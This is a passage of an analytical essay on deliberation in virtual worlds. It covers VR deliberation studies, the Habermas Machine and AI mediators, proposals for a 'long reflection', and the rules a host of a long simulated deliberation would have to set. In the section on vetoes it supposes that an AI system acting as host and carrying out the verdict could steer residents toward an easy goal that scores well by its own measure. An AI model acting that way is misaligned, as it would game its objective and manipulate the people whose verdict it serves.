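Research on deliberation in virtual reality is at a much earlier stage. López Guardiola and colleagues held two sessions on the same subject as Meta's forum, one in Horizon Worlds in May 2023 and one on a platform called Spatial that November. Trained moderators led small groups of avatars, which then gathered in a theatre or hall to question experts. The groups spoke for fairly equal time. When they returned to the larger room, people tended to sit with their small group.

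Fifteen people took part in Horizon Worlds and 16 in Spatial, but only 11 and 9 of them, respectively, answered the final survey. No changes of opinion were statistically significant in Horizon Worlds, but four were in Spatial. The researchers suggest that Spatial's more realistic avatars may have made people more open to changing their minds. With so many survey questions and so few people, several such results could easily arise by chance. The sessions also differed in participants, timetable and briefing. Only 30 people filled the 50 places in these two deliberations and an earlier 19-person pilot, so some attended more than once and at least one must have been in both deliberations.

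Neither session had a comparison group on video or in person. The three discussions of climate change that Steinfeld, Dumas and colleagues describe in *Exploring Intergroup Dynamics in Multi-User Social Virtual Reality Spaces using AI-driven Analytics* also lacked one. The researchers recruited 28 participants from more than 15 countries through Facebook pages for headset owners. Participants moved closer to people they agreed with, and many described the mood as lively and supportive. Some thought that holding the sessions in English had favoured fluent speakers. The researchers built each avatar from a profile picture and kept features such as skin tone and religious dress, so the avatars offered little anonymity.

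*Applying the Metaverse to Real-world Citizen Participation* reports a field experiment in which citizens discussed local politics with municipal officials. Participants preferred headsets to laptops, but that preference is not evidence of better reasoning. Immersion may even interfere with reasoning. Tassinari (2025), in *Study: Immersive experiences may influence votes more than facts do*, describes a Swiss experiment in which presenting a fictitious ballot issue in virtual reality could sway people's votes, sometimes regardless of the arguments. That experiment tested how people received information and involved no discussion, but it still gives organisers reason to worry about briefing people inside a world that somebody has designed.

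### The Habermas Machine

An AI system can also write statements for a divided group to endorse. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested one in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* and named it the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would come to agree.

Each member of a group, usually of five, privately writes a short opinion. One language model drafts many statements from these opinions, and another predicts how each member would rank them. The system uses the predicted rankings in a simulated election to pick the leading statements. Members then rank these themselves and write criticisms of the winner, which the system uses to produce revised statements for another vote.

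Suppose three members want to lower the voting age to 16 and two want to leave it alone. The candidate statements are "lower it", "leave it" and "try it in local elections". If all three supporters rank "lower it" first, it beats each of the others three to two. But if one supporter likes the trial best, and both opponents prefer a trial to a permanent change, the trial beats "lower it" three to two. It also beats "leave it" three to two, because every supporter prefers a trial to nothing. The compromise therefore wins only if someone in the majority prefers it to lowering the age everywhere. The criticisms give the minority another chance to influence the statement. In the experiments, minority opinions made up 29 percent of all opinions. They also had a weight of 29 percent in the first statements, which rose to 36 percent in the revised ones.

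Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56 percent of the time. The mediators were ordinary participants with some training and the promise of a bonus, so the result does not show that the machine would beat professionals. Groups also became less divided. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the gap between the percentages of a group on each side, and this gap grew by about eight points on average. In a group of five split three to two, one person joining the majority widens the gap from 20 points to 60, so the average change is equivalent to one person switching in one of every five such groups.

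Agreement did not increase in other groups that only read and rated one another's opinions, so the mediation seems to have mattered. Whether the mediator was an AI may have mattered less, because views converged similarly in rounds where people preferred the human mediator's statement.

The researchers also held a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people, representative of the UK population, over three weekly one-hour sessions. Unlike most citizens' assemblies, it had no expert testimony. They found some evidence that participants' opinions shifted in the same direction on five of nine questions. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60 to 75 percent, while opinions on Brexit did not change.

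### Later trials and criticisms of AI mediation

Members of these groups wrote to the machine and never spoke to one another. *Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, argues that AI should strengthen the human relationships in democratic participation. Tessler and colleagues accept that private mediation may deprive people of nonverbal cues and the chance to build such relationships. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (2026), members of the same team consider whether AI could ease the conflict Fishkin identified between equality, mass participation and careful discussion. But the loss of personal contact would grow with the size of the group, because while a system could read a thousand opinions, each person would know the others mainly through its summary.

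*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises another criticism, Volpe's argument that designing a system to maximise consensus may conflict with people's freedom to work out their own views together. Volpe adds that Habermas did not think deliberation should aim at consensus. Tessler and colleagues answer that a group can endorse a statement that fairly sets out a continuing disagreement. This is possible, but the machine chooses statements by how much it predicts people will like them, so it may pass over a candid account of a disagreement for a more agreeable statement.

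Live AI facilitators have done less well at producing agreement. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 879 people discussed in groups of three how to divide a real charity budget of $7,200. AI facilitators did not significantly increase consensus, but they moved some charities' shares by up to 5.5 percentage points. Participants preferred having a facilitator, most often because it made the discussion feel more inclusive, but participation was no more equal when measured from the transcripts. Each discussion lasted only five minutes, and groups already had an incentive to agree because agreement gave them more influence over the donations. The difference between how inclusive the discussions felt and how equally people took part also casts doubt on evidence from Meta's forum, where 78 percent of participants said members of their group had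 taken part relatively equally, because that figure is based on impressions rather than speaking times.

AI may help more before people start talking. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,173 Americans to spend seven minutes with a chatbot that questioned them about their views, answer similar questions alone in writing, or watch an irrelevant video. Participants then discussed a policy anonymously by text in groups of three. Groups that had used the chatbot scored 0.31 standard deviations higher on the Discourse Quality Index than the video groups, so about 62 percent of them would score above the average video group. The improvement was clearest in groups whose members disagreed.

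However, Li and colleagues used the same language model as the chatbot and to score the discussions. If participants picked up the chatbot's way of arguing, the model might have given them higher scores for it. They checked the scores against another model and had people review 108 messages, which makes this bias less likely to explain the whole effect.

AI mediators can also calm people down. In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (2026), negative emotion in disputants' messages fell after an AI mediator spoke, but not significantly after a human one did. These benefits depend on people agreeing to take part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) cites a study in which 1,850 Germans were less willing to join a deliberation if AI would facilitate it, though they had not seen what the AI could do.

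### Strangers who part, and neighbours who stay

These deliberations lasted from a few minutes to a few weeks of short sessions, and most were between strangers who had no reason to meet again. In Tessler and colleagues' experiments, the final survey came immediately after the discussion. Nesta measured attitudes during a three-and-a-half-hour workshop, and participants in the Finnish trial completed one survey afterwards. These studies don't show whether people keep a new opinion for a year when those around them disagree with it.

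In a persistent world, people who argue one day may have to join the same raid the next. Residents know one another's friends, debts and old quarrels, as the councillors of MediaMOO did when they judged SamIAm. This may make them more careful with one another, or less honest. They also lack an outside organiser like those in Finland, who had no stake in either side of the debate over fuel prices. A world's host chooses what residents may discuss, runs the software they use to discuss it, and must accept the result or overrule it. Meta's forum came closest to this, since the company chose the subject and would decide what to do with the answers. However, Stanford ran the method and an advisory committee checked the briefing materials.

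Residents can also leave. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation* (2025) points out that talk may seem more consensual because people have sorted themselves into like-minded groups and those who felt uncomfortable or unheard have left. This selective exit is easy to spot in a two-hour session, where an organiser can count how many people have left, but much harder after a year in a virtual world.

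## What would a host have to settle before holding a long deliberation in a built world?

Some philosophers and AI researchers have proposed deliberations lasting far longer than a year. They hope this would let people work out what is worth pursuing before anyone takes an irreversible step, such as giving a powerful AI system a fixed goal or settling other star systems. Some of this deliberation might take place in a simulated environment, and whoever built it would be the host.

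### Proposals for very long reflection

Indirect normativity is a way of giving an AI system values without listing them. The designer might instead refer to what a rational agent would value under ideal conditions, as the EA Forum's *Indirect normativity* explains. In *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012), the AI researcher Paul Christiano tried to state such a goal precisely. His definition places a model of a particular person in a hypothetical environment with vast computing power, where the person can think and build tools for as long as it takes. The AI's goal is whatever the person finally decides on.

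Nobody has to run this simulation. A definition can specify an answer that nobody has worked out, as "the smallest prime number with a billion digits" does, and an AI system could act on its best estimate of what the person would decide. Christiano did not consider this an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI, but thought it was the first precise goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences. Whoever writes the definition still acts as host, even if the world never exists, because they have to describe the environment, including whether the person is alone and what there is to read.

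The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill have promoted a related idea, the long reflection. In Ord's book *The Precipice*, humanity first makes itself safe from extinction and similar disasters, then works out what kind of future would be best. The EA Forum's *Long reflection* lists proposed lengths from "centuries (or more)" to perhaps a million years. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), MacAskill presents the long reflection as one possible form of a society on course for a very good future without yet knowing what that future is. Such a society might keep many options open, organise debate so that better arguments win over time, and make these arrangements hard to overturn.

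The same EA Forum entry records the objection that safety and reflection may not be separable stages. A government that prevented disasters by watching everyone, for example, would already have decided how much privacy is worth.

People could hold a long reflection in ordinary parliaments and universities. But in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse expect that advanced AI would let each person run billions of simulations of themselves reflecting for millions of years. Somebody would control the machines that run those simulations.

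### Different procedures may give different answers

These proposals assume that reflection can improve people's values, not just change them. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith doubts that there is a neutral way to tell the difference. He examines the view that something is valuable for a person because an idealised version of that person would value it. This view handles simple mistakes well. For example, a man who dotes on a puppy would stop worrying about its happiness if he learned it was a robot with no feelings. But idealisation also has to settle conflicts between things a person really cares about, and the result may depend on which arguments and experiences come first.

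In one of Carlsmith's examples, a novel containing no falsehoods regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist who hasn't read it may regard it as brainwashing, but after reading it she would say it had opened her eyes. A host stocking the library for a long deliberation has to decide whether to include that novel.

Even with every relevant fact, the altruist could not work out from the facts alone which of her values should give way. She could choose the procedure herself, but she may be torn between several, or choose one that she would reject if she thought longer. Asking her idealised self to choose is circular. It also rules out very few procedures, since someone brainwashed by a machine into caring only about paperclips would probably approve of the machine.

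Carlsmith accepts that many procedures might still agree about a lot, and suggests treating idealised selves as advisers whom a person may overrule. Forethought's essay is more pessimistic about agreement. Two people who set off from the same spot in slightly different directions will still be close together after ten metres, but far apart after a hundred miles. Similarly, people today may agree about morality because they have done so little reflecting, and could move apart as they do more. Even two people who came to believe in maximising happiness could disagree about which experiences are best, and each might find little value in the other's ideal future.

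The comparison with walking assumes that arguments don't tend to lead people to the same conclusions. If there is an objective moral truth, they might. According to the essay, agreement is more likely in that case, though probably not everyone would want to act on what they learned. Nobody has reflected on this scale, so neither Carlsmith nor Forethought can show that answers would diverge in practice. Still, their arguments make it hard for a host to claim that a particular environment simply lets people discover what they valued all along.

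### The inference from virtual worlds

Persistent virtual worlds suggest a more concrete reason to worry, which does not depend on any theory of value:

1. Built worlds develop norms that nobody designed.
2. Those norms affect who stays and what people are willing to say.
3. The conclusion of a deliberation depends on who is still there and what they have said.
4. The verdict therefore partly reflects the world in which people deliberated.

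The first premise has the most support. EverQuest's designers did not invent loot points, and Blizzard did not intend its group-finding tool to make strangers stop talking. The premise fits AI agents less well, since their instructions explain much of how they behaved in Emergence World. But groups of agents in the naming game came to favour a letter that individual agents had not favoured on their first move, so agents could surprise a host too. A person reflecting alone, as in the simplest version of Christiano's proposal, has nobody to share a norm with, so the premise would apply only once that person created copies or colleagues to talk to.

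The evidence for the second premise is uneven. Many of LambdaMOO's core members gradually left during its political years, and some VRChat users moved to private rooms to avoid harassment. Researchers know much less about what residents were afraid to say, because it doesn't appear in logs and transcripts. Forethought gives an example from outside virtual worlds. The president of the Mormon Church announced a revelation against plural marriage in 1890, after intense pressure from the US government, and most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy. The case suggests that outward conformity can become sincere belief, though government threats are much stronger pressure than disapproval from neighbours.

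Selective exit illustrates the third premise. Suppose 100 people deliberate, with 55 supporting a proposal and 45 opposing it. Other residents mock the supporters, so 15 supporters leave but only 3 opponents do. The proposal now loses by 42 to 40, although nobody has changed their mind. What people say can also change the result, if an argument that would have persuaded several of them never comes up.

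However, the Finnish trial of deliberation formats is good evidence that some changes of setting make little difference over a short period. The participants had no time to develop their own customs, so the trial cannot rule out larger effects over years.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but "partly" could refer to a very small influence. A verdict is still usable if participants would have supported it only slightly less in another world. The influence becomes serious if they would have reached the opposite verdict in another world that they would have considered just as fair. None of the studies of virtual worlds measured this.

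### Players are not delegates, and every society shapes its members

People enter most virtual worlds for fun, choose which one to join and can leave when they like. Someone who accepted a place in a deliberation about humanity's future would presumably take it more seriously, so problems specific to games, such as players stealing one another's items, probably won't carry over. Seriousness may not prevent more general problems, though. MediaMOO's council consisted of media researchers who used their real names, and it still became stuck over procedure.

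A host could avoid self-selection at the start by inviting people at random, but those still there ten years later would be the ones who had chosen to stay. Preventing people from leaving would keep the original group together, but it would trap anyone the others mistreated. The host would also no longer see people leave, which is the clearest sign that something has gone wrong.

A harder objection is that every society shapes its members. People who grew up in a village or a democracy also acquired norms that nobody designed. Forethought suggests that modern values might have been less individualistic if the Industrial Revolution had happened in China. If existing values depend on such accidents, it would be unfair to reject a built world merely because it influences people. A host would have to compare its participants with people under some other influence, since nobody lives outside every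 society.

This objection rules out demanding a neutral environment, but a built world still differs from an ordinary society. Villages and countries have neighbours with other customs, and no one can change their physical laws. A host can change what everyone in a world is able to do or see, perhaps without their noticing. A host who wanted a particular verdict would therefore have unusual means of getting it, and even an honest host's mistake could affect everyone at once.

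### Would comparing many worlds solve the problem?

A host could run many worlds and see whether they agree. If each world had different accidents, their effects might cancel out in the average, much as one unusual answer matters less in a large survey. This is the strongest reply to the inference, and it works if the worlds are independent enough.

Suppose each of *n* worlds rates the same proposal, and the ratings have variance *σ*². If the correlation between any two worlds' ratings is *ρ*, the variance of their average is:

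*σ*²(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) / *n*

The average of *m* independent worlds would have variance *σ*²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of worlds:

*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

With no correlation, ten worlds count as ten. With a correlation of 0.5, they count as 10/5.5, or about 1.8.

| Correlation between worlds | 10 worlds | 100 worlds | Limit as worlds are added |
|---|---|---|---|
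| 0 | 10 | 100 | none |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

The limit is 1/*ρ*, because adding worlds averages out only the differences between them. If they all share a mistaken assumption, running a thousand worlds instead of ten will not correct it.

Survey statisticians developed this correction for samples whose members resemble one another, and researchers now apply it to panels of language models. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine AI judges had an average correlation of 0.391 and counted as about 2.2 independent votes, with the first five supplying 90 percent of that total. The paper concludes that no panel of current models could exceed about 2.6 independent votes. That limit seems specific to the paper's judges and tasks, since *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that 16 judges from five model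 families counted as about 4.7.

Using different models helps, but only partly. *SynthAVE* (2026) tested 21 judges made from various models and prompts. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families. With the same correlations, ten worlds would count as about 1.7 independent worlds if they all used one model family and 2.5 if each used a different one. This is a rough guide, because the study concerned labelling products for online shops, a much smaller task than deliberating for years.

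Worlds full of copies of one model could also diverge by chance, as naming-game groups did when they settled on different letters. Their verdicts would then be less correlated but no wiser, since verdicts picked at random would be completely independent and still useless as advice.

A high correlation between worlds can also have a good cause, since worlds should agree about a sound argument. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) estimated a correlation of about 0.52 among five models, which makes them equivalent to about 1.6 independent ones. But that estimate is based on the models' answers, so it counts agreement on correct answers as well as shared mistakes. Researchers can separate the two when they have an answer key, but nobody has one for what humanity should value.

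A host could learn more by making the worlds differ on purpose. Suppose 40 worlds use copies of the same model, and the host randomly assigns 20 to vote publicly and 20 to vote in secret. If 15 of the public worlds approve a proposal but only 6 of the secret ones do, the voting method almost certainly affected the verdict. Both groups share the model's assumptions, so those assumptions alone can't explain the difference. But the result applies only to that model, and the host still couldn't tell which method gives the better answer.

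Running a deliberation in many worlds is better for showing how the environment influences the outcome than for establishing that a conclusion is right. The host would have to announce the design in advance and publish every run. Otherwise, it could keep starting new worlds until enough of them reached the answer it wanted. Such comparisons would be possible with people for a weekend or perhaps a year, but hardly for a reflection lasting centuries.

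### Who can overrule or end the process

A host that keeps a veto can intervene if residents start abusing one another or reach a dangerous conclusion. Forethought raises the possibility of ideas so catchy that almost anyone who considers them adopts them and then resists further change. Residents who adopted such an idea might not think they needed rescuing. When LambdaMOO's wizards took back power in 1996, they also argued that whoever runs the machine is accountable for what happens on it.

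If the host can reject any verdict it dislikes, it partly decides the outcome. Residents will know this, as MediaMOO's councillors did, and may start proposing only what the host will accept. A conflict of interest would be more dangerous if the host were an AI system that had to carry out the verdict, because it would do best by its own measure if residents chose an easy goal.

A host can reasonably give up its veto altogether if the deliberation only produces advice, since governments or voters can still decline to follow it. If the verdict will take effect automatically, the host has a stronger case for keeping a way to stop the deliberation. It could be allowed to pause the world on its own but need an independent body's agreement to end it, and have no power to alter the verdict. It should state the grounds for a pause beforehand. Otherwise it could claim an emergency when the debate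 was going badly for its own side.

The host would also have to settle what happens after the deliberation is stopped. If the host can carry on as before, it can get its way by stopping the deliberation. The rules could instead pass the records to a new group under a different host. If the residents are simulated people, ending their world might amount to killing them, so the host would need to decide what it owes them before the deliberation starts.

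### Entry, exit and lasting identity

Free exit protects people if the world turns nasty, and denying it to human participants would be hard to justify. But the people who leave may be the ones who disagree, which would distort the verdict. The host can reduce this distortion by interviewing everyone who leaves and publishing the verdict both with and without their last recorded opinions. The host could then separate value change into conversion, exit and entry to see how much of a shift came from people changing their minds.

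In a long deliberation, the rule for replacing people who leave matters more than the original selection. If 1,000 people begin and 5 percent of those remaining leave each month, only about two will still be there after ten years. At 1 percent a month, about 300 will. A closed group is easier to study and gives its members time to learn, but it shrinks and may become a clique. Open entry brings in new objections but also lets an organised bloc send in its supporters, as EVE Online's alliances do at elections. Drawing replacements by lot from the whole population avoids both problems fairly well, provided the host draws again when people refuse.

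AI agents can stay for the whole deliberation, but a host that upgrades their model replaces the entire population at once. Keeping the old model preserves continuity, but a newer one may reason better. A host could run both for a time and check whether they reach the same verdict.

Lasting identities let residents build trust and reputations, and recognise someone who returns after expulsion. They also make retaliation easier, but full anonymity causes problems too, as it did in SamIAm's case. For most purposes, a host could give each person one lasting pseudonym and have an independent registrar check that nobody has two. Real names make more sense when a participant has power over others or a financial interest in the result. Secret ballots can protect the final vote under either system.

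Copies make identity harder to define. If one agent splits into a thousand and each gets a vote, whoever pays for the copying controls the election. Giving all copies of a model a single vote prevents this, but it ignores any differences that have developed between them. As a compromise, the host could use the formula for effective numbers to weight a group of agents by how independently they err on questions with known answers, though that weight might not carry over to questions of value.

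### Amendable rules and protected dissent

With fixed rules, participants know what to expect and researchers can compare worlds. If residents can amend the rules, they can fix mistakes the designer did not foresee, but a high threshold for change can keep a bad arrangement in place, as LambdaMOO's two-thirds rule did.

A host can avoid that trap by making most procedures expire after a set time unless a simple majority renews them. It could entrench a few protections, such as the right to leave, by requiring a larger majority to change them. This would also partly provide the mix of open options and stable structures that Forethought recommends. Openness and stability still conflict over which rules to entrench, and the host makes that choice before any resident arrives.

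The host also has to decide what to do if residents want to stop reflecting. A commenter on *25 min talk on metaethical ai with questions from stuart* argues that people's moral views depend heavily on the status games they are caught up in, and that some of these games may make people want to freeze their views. A resident who earned respect by defending a doctrine could lose it if the question were reopened. Requiring two votes several years apart, with some new participants in the second, would make it harder for residents to close a debate to protect their status. But endless debate suits whoever benefits from the present arrangements, so the rules also need a way to end it.

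Dissenters need protection from other residents as well as from the host, as other players' treatment of Twixt in City of Heroes showed. The host could punish threats and forbid expulsion for opinions, which favours open debate. The host could instead give dissenters a separate space, which is safer for them, but others may then never hear their arguments. A right to attach a minority report to any verdict is easy to provide and works with either arrangement.

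Unlimited speaking time favours whoever has the most free time, so it doesn't necessarily protect dissent. Equal speaking time prevents this, but it may also silence the one person who has noticed a serious problem and needs an hour to explain it. A host could set equal time limits in the main debate and leave written submissions unlimited. Paid staff could summarise the submissions, and their authors could correct the summaries.

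Private surveys would help show whether the protection works. If 40 percent of residents oppose a proposal in the survey but only 5 percent of speeches criticise it, people are probably afraid to speak or think it is pointless. Asking residents how many others they think oppose it would show whether they are misjudging one another's views, as the landlords did about unmarried tenants.

### Outside observers

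Residents of a built world need someone who can inspect the host's conduct, so that they don't have to rely on a spy, as EVE Online's players did in the T20 scandal. That person would need access to the code, the logs, and a record of every change to either, kept so that the host cannot secretly edit it. A public record would let anybody check, but people may perform for an audience or avoid saying things they could later regret. A few auditors sworn to confidentiality would disturb the discussion less, but outsiders would have to trust them. Publishing the full record after a delay of several years would suit a long deliberation better than a short one, because the long one might still be under way when outsiders read the record, so they could act on what they found.

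With AI agents, auditors could go further by questioning copies, or by moving the same agents to a new environment to see whether they still defended their verdict. Human participants could similarly leave the world for six months before a final vote. If many of them changed their minds at home, the host would have to find out whether they had escaped pressure in the world or come under different pressure at home.

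Even honest auditors may be unable to judge the result. Forethought compares explaining a distant conclusion to explaining online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE. If residents reflected for a thousand years without reporting back, outsiders would have to decide whether to take the verdict on trust. A host could have residents publish their reasoning every few years and wait for outsiders' replies before going on. This would slow the deliberation and expose it to outsiders' prejudices, but the people who had to live with the verdict could follow the reasoning and object along the way.
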